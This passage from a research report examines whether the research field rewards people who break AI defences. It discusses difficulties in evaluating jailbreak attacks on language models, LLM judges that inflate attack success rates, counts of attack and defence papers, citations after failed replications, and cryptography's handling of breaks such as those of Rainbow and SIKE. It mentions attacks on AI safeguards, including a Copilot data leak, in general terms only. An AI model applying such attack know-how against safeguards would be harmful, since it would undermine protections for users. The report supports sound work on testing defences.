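Everyone can agree on how much an attacker may change an image, and both the Sabre claim and the faulty refutation went wrong over that limit. Two position papers from early 2025 argue that work on language models has lost this advantage, one by Rando and colleagues and the other, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues.

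Anyone can count an image classifier's wrong labels, but people can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful. It's also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model then produces harmful content, but this reveals nothing new about its weaknesses.

Researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers, which can make either the attack or the defence look better than it is. Many of these judges inflate the attack's success rate by counting any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it's harmless. A builder could also put the same judge inside the defence and block every answer it flags, so the defence would get a perfect score by definition. Schwinn and colleagues cite research in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate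 than random guessing.

The grey image also has no equivalent for language models. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can swap it for a different picture, so a defence that seems to survive unlimited changes hasn't been tested properly. Attackers of language models can already type whatever they like, and automated attacks still often fail, even against models with no special defence. A referee therefore can't tell from a low success rate whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak. When both papers appeared, manual attacks still worked better than automated ones, so a serious adaptive evaluation took a lot of human effort. For an outsider, this means an attempt takes more work and its success is harder to prove.

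Checking somebody else's break is harder too. Anyone could download Sabre's code and run it, but companies change their commercial models without announcing it. If an attack stops working after a month, the company may have fixed the problem, or the original report may have been wrong. Schwinn and colleagues complain that researchers chase record success rates on commercial models instead of doing repeatable work on open ones. Later evaluations have shown that some language-model defences were less robust than their builders thought.

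Rando and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers are less pessimistic. Some think the mess is just a result of working on real systems rather than toy problems. Others argue that a language model is conceptually easier to protect because it only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier must be able to use every label when that label is correct. These are reasonable points about how hard it is to build a defence, but they don't help a referee compare two breaks.

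Both groups want researchers to work on narrower problems. Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it reports a real-world vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and referees to judge it on that basis. For a paper on a real-world vulnerability, showing that people can make a model produce harmful content is worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific work, they favour small, formally defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues would test one kind of harm at a time. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although not every developer has tried to prevent it.

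Schwinn and colleagues also propose shared leaderboards, even though they blame much of the lack of progress on image defences on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers. A leaderboard would make it easier to compare and credit attacks, but it would rank defences by how well they resist existing attacks. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had already survived attacks borrowed from earlier papers.

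## What publication counts and citations show about who is rewarded

Carlini's prizes show what a specialist can win by breaking defences, but one exceptional career is weak evidence of whether the field as a whole favours attacks. Zhang tried to find out by counting the papers cited in 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy. Most of the reviews came from leading security conferences. He labelled each cited paper as an attack, a defence or neither, usually from its title and the review's description of it. After removing duplicates, he had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence.

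The imbalance is modest and depends heavily on which reviews he chose. One review, about attacks on models that the attacker can only query from outside, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, about defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attacks per defence. Leaving out the first review would lower that ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the second would raise it to 1.92.

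Twelve of the 16 reviews in Zhang's table cite more attacks than defences. He discounts the defence-heavy reviews because most are about a particular defence technique. But he also points out that the five most attack-heavy reviews are each about a particular kind of attack, so by the same reasoning they should be discounted too.

Removing the duplicates took out 143 attack entries and only 45 defence entries, so attacks appeared in more than one review more often than defences did. Attack papers may become better known, or the attack reviews may overlap more, since two of them cover nearly the same attacks on federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data.

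Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence across the 15 for which he calculated a ratio. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, because a survey with five attacks per defence adds 5 to the sum, while one with five defences per attack adds only 0.2. Pooling the papers in those 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 attacks per defence. His table also lists a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data) with 14 attacks and 68 defences but no ratio. Including it lowers the pooled ratio to 1.45 attacks per defence.

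### Security conferences and machine-learning conferences differ

The clearest pattern in Zhang's data concerns where the papers appeared. Among the papers cited in the 16 reviews, security venues had published 189 attacks and 90 defences, or 2.10 to 1. AI venues had published 332 attacks and 297 defences, or 1.12 to 1. Individual conferences vary much more:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
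| --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security | security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | general AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | computer vision | 17.00 |

The vision ratios probably come from very few defence papers, so the exact values mean little. But at the three main machine-learning conferences, defences slightly outnumber attacks. This fits Carlini's decision to exclude machine-learning conferences from his dinner offer because they accept too many defences. The complaint that the field prefers attacks is better supported at security and vision conferences than at NeurIPS.

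Zhang suggests that the difference reflects what each community likes to publish. This is plausible, because security researchers have long treated finding a hole in a system as a contribution in its own right. But researchers who build defences may also prefer to send them to machine-learning conferences, in which case the security venues would publish few defences even if their referees had no preference.

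### Why attacks might be easier to publish

Zhang offers several explanations, starting with novelty. Each new model gives attackers a new target, and a researcher who applies a known technique to it can present the result as new. Zhang cites a review that describes a surge of papers after the release of the GPT models. These papers tried to determine whether a given text was in a language model's training data, and according to the review, many of them used weak or flawed evaluations. A builder who wants to publish something new has to show that it survives adaptive evaluation, which is much harder.

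Zhang thinks referees also hold builders to a higher standard. An attack can succeed against one version of one model under conditions that suit the attacker. For example, some attacks on federated learning reconstruct people's private data from the updates their devices send, and work best when each update comes from a single training example. A builder's defence has to work for many models and against many attackers without making the system slow or inaccurate. A defence against one danger can also make another worse, for instance by making a model harder to fool but less private.

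Zhang adds that attacks keep their prestige for longer than defences. Researchers often regard a new vulnerability as a lasting insight into how models behave, even after the attack itself is out of date, whereas they expect someone to break a new defence eventually. This is Zhang's interpretation of the field, as he has no measurements of prestige.

Cost also affects which work gets published. With fairly accessible laboratory equipment, researchers can extract a neural network by measuring physical signals from the hardware that runs it. Preventing this may require redesigning the hardware, which few university groups could do. Companies do more of that kind of work but have little reason to publish it. One of Zhang's reviews reports that its authors knew of no industry defences against several kinds of model theft, though companies may have kept theirs secret.

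This last explanation weakens his case about incentives. If companies build defences without publishing them, the literature will contain too few defences even though the people who build them are well paid.

Zhang responds to the objection that a young field ought to produce more attacks because researchers have to learn how AI systems fail before they can protect them. He accepts this for some areas but says that researchers have already spent years mapping model theft and attacks on image classifiers and training-data privacy. He also argues that if the field's youth explained the imbalance, the gap should have shrunk as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022.

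The argument from the widening gap is weak because Zhang compares numbers of papers, not ratios. If researchers published 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers in one year, and 120 and 100 a few years later, the gap would have grown tenfold while the ratio stayed the same. The apparent narrowing after 2022 isn't evidence against his claim either, because reviews take time to write and cite few recent papers.

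The other objection is that plenty of defences exist but few organisations can use them, because they slow systems down or require new hardware. More defence papers would not solve this problem. Zhang agrees this is true in some areas and says the field should also support engineering and maintenance. But he thinks public research is still necessary, because nobody outside a company can check or build on a defence the company keeps to itself.

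### What the counts leave out

Zhang acknowledges that reviews reflect how their authors see the field and don't measure its total output. He also says his sample may not properly cover safety, alignment and governance, and he doesn't recommend any particular incentive.

Zhang also has no data on submissions, so his ratios don't measure how referees treat attacks and defences. Suppose a conference receives 300 attack papers and 100 defence papers, and accepts 60 attacks and 30 defences. It publishes two attacks for every defence, much like the security venues in his data, even though it accepted 30% of the defences and only 20% of the attacks. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Zhang's data.

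A researcher's incentives depend on the credit they can expect for a month's work, so even real acceptance rates wouldn't show whether attacks or defences are better rewarded. If an attack takes two months and a defence takes eight, attacks could be the better choice even at a lower acceptance rate. Zhang's explanations are mostly about this difference in effort, which his counts don't measure.

The counts are also weak evidence about breakers, as this report uses the term, because Zhang did not record whether each attack targeted a published defence. Judging by the subjects of the reviews, most probably did not, since researchers can steal a model or identify its training data without defeating a defence. He also counts tools for avoiding facial recognition as attacks, although people may use them to protect their privacy.

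Zhang's counts also have no category for reviewers who show that attacks are exaggerated, because his rules classify surveys as neither attack nor defence. In three of his 16 reviews, researchers did a breaker's job on attack papers. One is about pitfalls in evaluating attacks, another describes research on identifying training data as "rushing nowhere", and a third found that some threats to federated learning are weaker than earlier papers had claimed.

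### How criticism of a particular paper fares

Schaeffer and colleagues, who want conferences to set up a track for refutations, give examples of criticism that brought its authors little credit. One is "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a 2019 article in the online journal Distill that disputed an influential account of why adversarial examples exist. It has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. But any reply to a famous paper will probably look unsuccessful by this measure, because people cite famous papers for many reasons unrelated to the point in dispute.

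Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning a document into a list of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible, but his comments were scattered across the internet, and two other researchers did not piece the story together until 2023. Many people who cite Doc2Vec presumably just use it, and the method may be useful to them even if the original results were wrong. Still, anyone who trusted those results was unlikely to find the correction.

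Jordan left even less of a record in the literature, because he reported a badly tuned comparison only on Twitter. The comparison came from a 2024 paper that proposed a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and claimed that it beat a widely used one. Anyone who searches the literature will find that claim but not the correction, and Jordan has no publication to show for his work.

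Even a correction published in a proper paper can have little effect on the work that relied on the mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a language model's answers shift when it writes several and someone keeps only the best. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a system is optimised too hard for a flawed measure of quality. Two later papers showed that the formula gives only a loose upper limit on the shift. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has redone the earlier studies with the correct calculation. Redoing them would be tedious, and if the old conclusions held up, referees would not consider the results new.

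Critics of award-winning papers may have to publish informally. One of the outstanding papers at ICML 2022 claimed that a way of compressing training data also made models private. Carlini and two colleagues replied in a preprint that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. Orabona later argued that the main result of an outstanding paper at ICML 2023 was eight years old. The large machine-learning conferences generally have no procedure for attaching such criticism to the paper, so a hiring committee that sees the award may never learn of it.

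Schaeffer and colleagues chose these examples to support a proposal, and some come from their own disputes. Orabona, for instance, is a co-author. They acknowledge that each anecdote probably has another side. They also mention a critique that won an award. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found that many claimed improvements were not improvements.

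Agarwal's paper and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's prize-winning 2018 paper both tested many papers at once and drew a lesson that other researchers could use. Jordan, by contrast, found one mistake in one paper. His finding might have saved engineers a good deal of money, but it gave other researchers less to build on, and conferences reward work that others can build on.

### Do unreliable papers earn more citations?

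Machine-learning researchers have hardly studied whether reliable work is rewarded. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) notes that very few papers have looked at incentives for rigour in science. The best-known evidence comes from outside machine learning.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used three large projects that had tried to replicate experiments from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. It compared the citations of 80 papers up to the end of 2019. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. That gap is large, since an average paper in *Nature* or *Science* received around 40 citations a year.

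The gap did not close after the replication projects published their results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later papers citing the failed experiments mentioned the failure. They also found that experts who bet on the replication results had less confidence in the more cited papers. They suggest that referees may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but say their data can't establish the cause.

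Raff (2022) reanalysed Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* and disputed their finding that papers that fail to replicate are cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used a Poisson model, a standard tool for counts, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. With a mean of 438 citations, the standard deviation should have been about 21, but it was about 710 (a variance of 504,639). A few extremely popular papers can therefore have a large influence on the result. Raff tried six combinations of model and citation data, and the papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of them.

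Raff's objection to the model isn't decisive, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had allowed for different citation levels in the three projects and had calculated their margins of error in a way that tolerates a wider spread. A more serious problem is that Raff found 139 papers in their data and couldn't work out, even with their help, how they had arrived at 80. If the result depends on which papers are included, it can't support a general claim that unreliable work is rewarded.

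Raff then built a model that follows each paper's citations year by year and treats each field separately. He found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but in medicine, papers that replicated had more citations. In a separate analysis of machine learning papers whose results he had earlier tried to reproduce, the reproducible papers also had more citations, as did papers with public code. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* mentions a second study that found a similar link. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) reports that in AI for healthcare, highly cited papers more often follow reproducible practices. This is a weaker finding because it concerns how researchers shared their work, not whether anyone reproduced it.

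This is mildly good news for careful builders, but Raff chose many of the machine-learning papers out of personal interest, and the link may not be causal. A method that others can get to work will attract users who cite it. A method can also be reproducible and still fail when someone tries to break it. Anyone who ran Sabre's original code would presumably have got the same impressive figures as its builders, because the mistake was in the code.

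### Citations after a failed replication

A researcher who builds a method has more to fear from someone breaking it if their work loses citations as a result. Several groups have measured how many citations psychology studies lose after a failed replication, and they found small losses.

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, studied four cases in which the replication was far stronger than the original. One original experiment found that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. It had 67 participants, while the replication had 2,141 in 23 laboratories and found essentially no effect. Yet researchers cited the original 191 times in 2015, the year before the replication appeared, and 199 times in 2019. The share of citations supporting the original claim barely changed, from 79%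 to 77%.

Another of the experiments had suggested that smiling makes cartoons seem funnier. After 17 laboratories failed to replicate it, the share of citations that were supportive fell from 88% to 78%, and the share that were critical rose from 0% to 7%. By 2019, 41% of papers that cited the original also cited the replication, compared with 18% in the self-control case. Some authors may have known about a failed replication and rejected it for good reasons, but across all the cases, only about half of the 60 papers that cited both studies and still supported the original gave any argument in its defence.

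*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed a broader sample of 98 articles published in 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original article also cited the attempt to replicate it.

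Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, had more data than von Hippel and found a clearer decline. For 228 papers that had failed to replicate, they compared citations after the failure with the number predicted from each paper's earlier record. The average fell from about 24 citations a year to about 21, a drop of 14%, and the loss grew over time. The two results do not really conflict, because von Hippel's smaller sample could easily have missed a drop of that size. Clark and colleagues warn that some of the decline may have other causes, such as psychologists' growing distrust of older methods.

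In the model of the builder's choice, a 14% drop in citations would make L, the builder's loss from exposure, quite small. Biologists who lost a race to solve a protein structure had a larger loss, receiving 21% fewer citations than the winners. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different fields and methods, but it suggests that a researcher who worries about citations has at least as much reason to fear being late as being wrong.

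Researchers who carry out a failed replication can earn a fair number of citations. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a catalogue of psychological findings that later work called into question, gives dated figures for a 1996 paper claiming that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. By October 2021 the paper had 5,938 citations on Google Scholar, and a critique from 2012 had 757. That is 13% of the original's total, but the critique had been out for much less time. It received about 80 citations per year, compared with about 235 for the original. Two other critiques of the same finding had only 21 citations each, and one of them had appeared a year before the widely cited one.

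The self-control replication did about as well, with 258 citations in three and a half years. But many authors across 23 laboratories share the credit, and few doctoral students could organise a project that large. Jordan's tweets may be the more realistic comparison for an AI researcher working alone.

A published break may reduce an AI defence's influence more than a failed replication reduces a psychology study's. When psychologists defended an original study against Hardwicke's replications, they mostly argued that the new experiment had differed in some important way. A defence's builder can't easily say that about an attack that runs on the builder's own code. But a break can only reduce a defence's influence if people hear about it, and psychologists often ignored even unusually large, well-publicised replications.

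### How both complaints can be true

Zhang and Schaeffer et al. are mostly discussing different kinds of work. An attack on a newly released model is new work, which security conferences like to publish, and people who later improve on the attack or try to stop it will cite the paper. A paper showing that one published defence doesn't work has a much smaller audience, mainly people who were going to use or cite that defence, unless it also supplies a useful tool, as Carlini and Wagner's did in 2016. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, list the lack of citations among the reasons researchers in many fields don't write up negative results.

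Builders can likewise get too little credit for good defences and lose too little over bad ones. So many defences have failed that referees and readers have reason to doubt a new one, even if its builder has tested it thoroughly. And if AI researchers cite failed work as psychologists do, the builder of a broken defence keeps most of the citations. Better rewards for careful testing could help with both problems, because a defence that has withstood a capable breaker deserves more trust than one that nobody has seriously tried to break.

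## Cryptography and computer security: fields that reward breakers

A failed replication in psychology reduces citations of the original study by about a seventh. In cryptography, a good attack can remove a method from use, and the attacker may win a prize. The clearest examples come from open competitions, in which a public body invites designs, lets anyone attack them, and adopts some of the unbroken ones as standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been running one since 2016 to replace the encryption and digital signatures that protect internet traffic, because a large quantum computer could break the current ones.

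### How an open competition works

NIST began by defining what counts as a break. A general-purpose encryption scheme is broken if an attacker who can get any other message decrypted learns anything about the target message. A signature scheme is broken if an attacker who has collected signatures on messages of their choosing can sign a new one.

NIST also set five levels of strength, based on how much computation it takes to break a scheme. At the lowest level, the best attack must take more computation than trying every key of AES-128, an established cipher with 2^128 possible keys. A designer therefore claims only that every attack takes too much computation, not that no attack exists. Anyone who finds an attack that takes less than the required amount has refuted the claim.

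*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST narrowed down the 82 schemes that designers had submitted by the November 2017 deadline. NIST accepted the 69 that met its requirements and put them online for anyone to examine. Researchers published attacks, argued about them on a public mailing list and presented results at NIST's conferences. NIST kept 26 schemes in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four to standardise and kept another four for further study. Security was the most important criterion, and NIST dropped many schemes because of published attacks.

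NIST let designers make small changes between rounds, but not submit a new design under the old name. The signature scheme GeMSS suffered a catastrophic attack in the third round. Researchers had ideas for repairing it, but NIST dropped it, judging that the repairs would change the scheme too much and make it unacceptably slow. No such rule limited changes when Sabre's builders kept sending Carlini new code.

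NIST's definitions were still open to dispute, because attacks use time, memory and hardware in different proportions and experts disagree about how to combine these into one measure. Alagic and colleagues also note that few people had published attacks designed to account realistically for memory use, so nobody could be sure how good such attacks might become.

### The breaks of Rainbow and SIKE

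Rainbow was one of NIST's three finalist signature schemes. Signatures let a browser or messaging app check who sent something. Anyone able to forge them could impersonate others or send out malicious software updates, as IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* explains.

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005. Beullens (2022) wrote in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that research on attacking it had mostly settled down after 2008, until the competition gave people a reason to try again. During the third round, he reduced the computation needed to break Rainbow's weakest version by a factor of about a million. The attack still required far more computation than anyone could carry out, and the Rainbow team argued that their scheme still met NIST's requirements. Other researchers then accounted for memory in their estimates and concluded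 that Rainbow did not meet them.

Beullens, a postdoctoral researcher at IBM in Zurich, settled the matter with an attack that he could run. A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations, and the secret key includes a hidden set of solutions that make all of them zero. His program guesses a vector at random and uses it to generate extra linear equations, which shrink the search. With a probability of about 1 in 15, one of the hidden solutions also satisfies the extra equations, and the program can find it. Each guess takes 3 hours and 32 minutes on a standard laptop, so on average the attack takes

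15.06 × 3.53 hours ≈ 53 hours

That was for the weakest version from the second round. The team had since made it slightly larger, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new version would take 2^8 = 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. Breaking the strongest version was still far from feasible, at roughly 2^206 elementary operations. NIST dropped every version. After the attacks, it doubted that a secure version of Rainbow could perform any better than UOV, the simpler scheme from which Rainbow was derived.

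SIKE, a scheme that lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel, was one of four that NIST kept for further study in July 2022. It was based on SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011, and nobody had seriously weakened SIKE since. On 30 July, someone posted a link on NIST's mailing list to a paper by two researchers at KU Leuven.

Castryck and Decru reported in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that their program recovered a key from the weakest version of SIKE in about 62 minutes. The strongest version took 20 hours and 37 minutes. They used a single core of an ordinary processor, which *Communications of the ACM* identifies as an ageing Intel Xeon. Their attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani proved in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed.

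In Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*, Dustin Moody of NIST called the attack on SIKE a very nice result and a sign that the evaluation was working. He also said that NIST had seen no weaknesses in SIKE until then. The competition did catch the flaw before SIKE became a standard, but SIKE had already passed three rounds of public scrutiny with a flaw that let one old processor core break it in an hour. Specialists missed that flaw for years, so a few weeks of refereeing should not reassure anyone that an AI defence is secure.

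### Money, prizes and second place

Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design SIKE, published two miniature versions of it in June 2021 and offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking them. Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) records that Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one that August. Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 on 22 July 2022, eight days before the link to their paper appeared on NIST's list.

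They then won the best paper award at Eurocrypt 2023, one of the main cryptography conferences. Beullens shared an award for early-career researchers at Crypto 2022. All four papers honoured at Eurocrypt 2023 were attacks, according to the awards list of IACR, the association that runs both conferences. That year was unusual, though. The best papers at Eurocrypt and Crypto in 2022 both presented new constructions, so cryptographers don't simply prefer attacks.

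The two honourable mentions at Eurocrypt 2023 also went to attacks on SIDH. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas. Under a strict priority rule, Maino and Martindale would have got little credit. But they developed an attack that worked in cases the first one didn't cover, and their paper received one of the mentions.

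Giacomo Pope, one of their co-authors, had started by checking somebody else's result. He rewrote the Castryck–Decru attack in free software within nine days, as he describes in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022). According to an article from his employer, NCC Group (2023), this work led to the collaboration with Maino and Martindale. Researchers who re-test a break of an AI defence can rarely expect a similar opportunity. Pope benefited partly because the first attack had opened up new mathematics in which there was more to find.

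The $50,000 and the awards came only after the attacks had worked. Before that, a fellowship from a Flemish research foundation supported Beullens, and a European grant supported Castryck and Decru. Prizes may have made the topic more attractive, but research funding paid for the work while it could still have failed.

### How the losing designers responded

Jao replied 14 minutes after the link appeared on the mailing list, in the thread *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, started by Doge Protocol (2022). The thread shows that he already knew about the paper and had been waiting for Castryck and Decru to announce it themselves. He called the result legitimate and very impressive, and congratulated them. He mentioned a change that might save SIKE but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse." Eleven days later, another cryptographer reported a two-page paper that claimed to break the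 changed version too.

Jao also told The Hacker News (2022) that the attack broke SIKE, and listed which related schemes it did and didn't affect. The team's website, SIKE's *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, now warns people not to use SIKE. Another company, xx network, had already built SIDH into its messaging app. In *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx*, its developers thanked Castryck and Decru and promised a replacement. It was easier for them to stay calm because the app also used conventional encryption, which still protected users' messages.

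Having a scheme broken can still be painful. A host of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever introduced its episode on the attack as "a bit of a day of grieving" for SIDH. Rainbow's designers had defended their scheme against the earlier, impractical attack, as most builders would.

Their careers in the field continued, though. NIST opened a second competition for signatures, and *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) lists nine schemes still in it. One is UOV, whose submission team includes Ding and Schmidt, who designed Rainbow, and Beullens, who broke it. Another is SQIsign, which De Feo helped design and which uses some of the mathematics used to break SIDH.

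### Earning trust by breaking other people's ciphers

Beullens followed a path that cryptographers have long recommended. In a 1998 memo to amateur cipher designers, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. A designer's failure to break their own cipher is therefore weak evidence that it is secure, unless the designer is known to be good at breaking ciphers. Schneier advised beginners to practise on ciphers that others had already broken, then break new ones and publish the results. Until they did, he warned, nobody would take their designs seriously.

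This norm gives aspiring builders a reason to spend years breaking things. It also improves the tests they run on their own work. In the model of the builder's choice, an experienced breaker finds flaws with a higher probability d and at a lower cost c, and risks their reputation by publishing something a colleague can quickly break.

AI safety has no comparable expectation. A student can publish a first defence without ever having attacked one, and referees rarely ask about it. Some researchers do both, and Carlini and Tramèr, who are known for breaking defences, have co-written a paper on one with a mathematical guarantee. Adopting Schneier's norm would keep out newcomers who have good ideas but no record of breaking things. NIST avoided this by accepting schemes from anyone and relying on the public to test them.

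### Credit for software flaws

Most security researchers look for mistakes in software rather than in mathematics, and they have a separate system for claiming credit. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has assigned reference numbers to publicly known flaws, and a researcher can list these numbers on a CV without writing a paper. The Heartbleed bug, which let strangers read the memory of web servers, is CVE-2014-0160. When the developers of OpenSSL, the affected software, announced the bug in 2014, they thanked Neel Mehta of Google for finding it and two other people for preparing the fix.

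Finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately, allowing some time for a repair, and then publishing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives developers 90 days. The deadline protects users for a while, and it protects the finder because a developer can't postpone publication forever by ignoring the report. Carlini wrote to Sabre's builders for six weeks without an agreed deadline, so he had to decide for himself when to stop waiting.

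People can also use this system to obtain numbers for trivial or mistaken reports, which makes the numbers worth less to the people who deserve them. In 2023 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, discovered that somebody had registered a bug he had fixed in 2019. He didn't consider it a security flaw, but the US vulnerability database had initially rated it 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

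Academic security conferences reward attacks on products as well. The IACR list includes a 2021 best paper award for researchers who showed how to unlock a Tesla Model X and drive it away. An improvement on a known attack can win a prize if it is large enough. In 2023, a paper on MEGA, a cloud storage service, shared a best paper award. An earlier attack needed 512 logins to recover a user's private key, and the new paper reduced that to six. It also introduced techniques that cryptographers could use elsewhere.

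Companies have issued CVE numbers for some attacks on AI products, including one in 2025 that made Microsoft's Copilot leak data. The CVE system works less well for defences published in papers, because they have no version number and usually no vendor responsible for repairing them. A researcher who breaks one therefore usually has only its authors to notify.

### Four conditions, tested against AI safety

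Cryptography rewards people who break schemes partly because the field agrees on what counts as a break. InstaHide shows what can happen without that agreement. It was designed to let several organisations train a model together without revealing their private images to each other. Its builders blended each image with a few others, randomly flipped the signs of the pixel values, and presented the result as private. In November 2020, a team including Carlini and Tramèr published an attack that recovered recognisable versions of the hidden images, even from a challenge that InstaHide's builders had set. The next month, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, and Carlini objected publicly.

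It isn't clear whether the judges knew about the attack. If they did, they could still have told themselves that it contradicted none of the builders' claims, because the builders had never defined privacy. In NIST's competition, a scheme had to meet a stated definition of security, and recovering the secret would have shown that it didn't.

Defences for image classifiers usually define what counts as a break, but safeguards for language models rarely do, and they almost never state how much effort an attack should take. Because NIST set levels for how much computation an attack should require, researchers could earn credit for partial progress, such as Beullens's first attack on Rainbow, which nobody could run but which showed how much of the safety margin had been lost. The levels also made it possible to publish findings that an attack was harder than expected. Early in the competition,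 researchers found that the best attack then known on SIKE required more computation than its designers had assumed, and the designers responded by making the keys smaller. A similar result for a language model would be hard to express, since the effort a manual attack takes depends on who is attacking.

Cryptographers can also verify a claimed break quickly. Microsoft had published a fingerprint of each correct answer in its SIKE challenge, so checking a claimed solution took a moment. According to his slides, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland planned to solve the $50,000 challenge live in under five minutes, in a talk he gave two days after the attack appeared on NIST's list. In AI safety, anyone can check a break of an image defence if the code is public, although the buggy attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows that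 they also have to check that the attack stayed within the allowed limits. Breaks of commercial language models are harder to confirm because the models can change without notice.

A break must also have consequences, and AI research differs most from cryptography in this respect. NIST dropped Rainbow and GeMSS. It formally kept SIKE in the fourth round, and FedScoop reported that the team would have 18 to 24 months to find a repair, but no workable one emerged. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros et al., 2025) names HQC as the only scheme chosen from that round.

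No machine-learning conference has comparable power over a method. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody can compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and that authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. In one case they describe, Schaeffer commented publicly on a submission to ICLR 2025 before the conference made its decision, saying that the paper had deliberately left out contradictory evidence. The committee member handling the paper rejected it, but somebody more senior overruled the decision, and the conference selected the paper for special attention. This is the critics' own account. Whoever was right, a conference decides only what to publish. Companies decide separately whether to deploy a safeguard, and they don't have to announce that they have dropped one.

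The last condition is that a builder can lose without disgrace. NIST accepted 69 schemes in the first round and has chosen five, so almost all of them have lost, many without anyone breaking them. A loss that common is weak evidence against the builder. Many AI builders behave as well as Jao did, and every team that replied to Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 agreed that the attacks worked. But the stakes can be different. Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* lists Amazon and Microsoft among the organisations behind SIKE, and neither depended on it for revenue, whereas an AI company's safeguards protect a product it is already selling.

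### Where the comparison breaks down

Cryptographers can build a safety margin into a cipher, an advantage that no reward system could give to AI safety. Adding one bit to the key doubles the work of trying every key but barely affects the user. The margin can therefore be enormous, and an attack that uses up part of it still leaves everyone time to switch to another cipher. Nobody knows how to build a similar margin into a neural network, and even adversarial training only partly protects one against altered images.

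NIST also concentrated attention on a few targets, with specialists spending about eighteen months on the 15 schemes in the third round. The second round of its newer signature competition ended in May 2026 after 18 months of public attacks, according to Quantum Computing Report. NeurIPS, by contrast, received over 27,000 submissions in a single year, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Even if only a small fraction propose safeguards, there are too many for the available breakers to test, and most will never matter enough to justify the effort. A competition would work better for a short list of methods that companies intend to use.

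A useful attack can earn far more citations in machine learning than in cryptography, because machine learning is a much bigger field. Carlini's 2016 paper has overtaken classic code-breaking papers in citations, including the ones that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, two of the most important methods for attacking ciphers. It has also overtaken the papers on the number field sieve, the best known way of factoring the large numbers on which much current encryption depends. But in cryptography, a correct attack on a specific scheme has a better chance of changing what people use.

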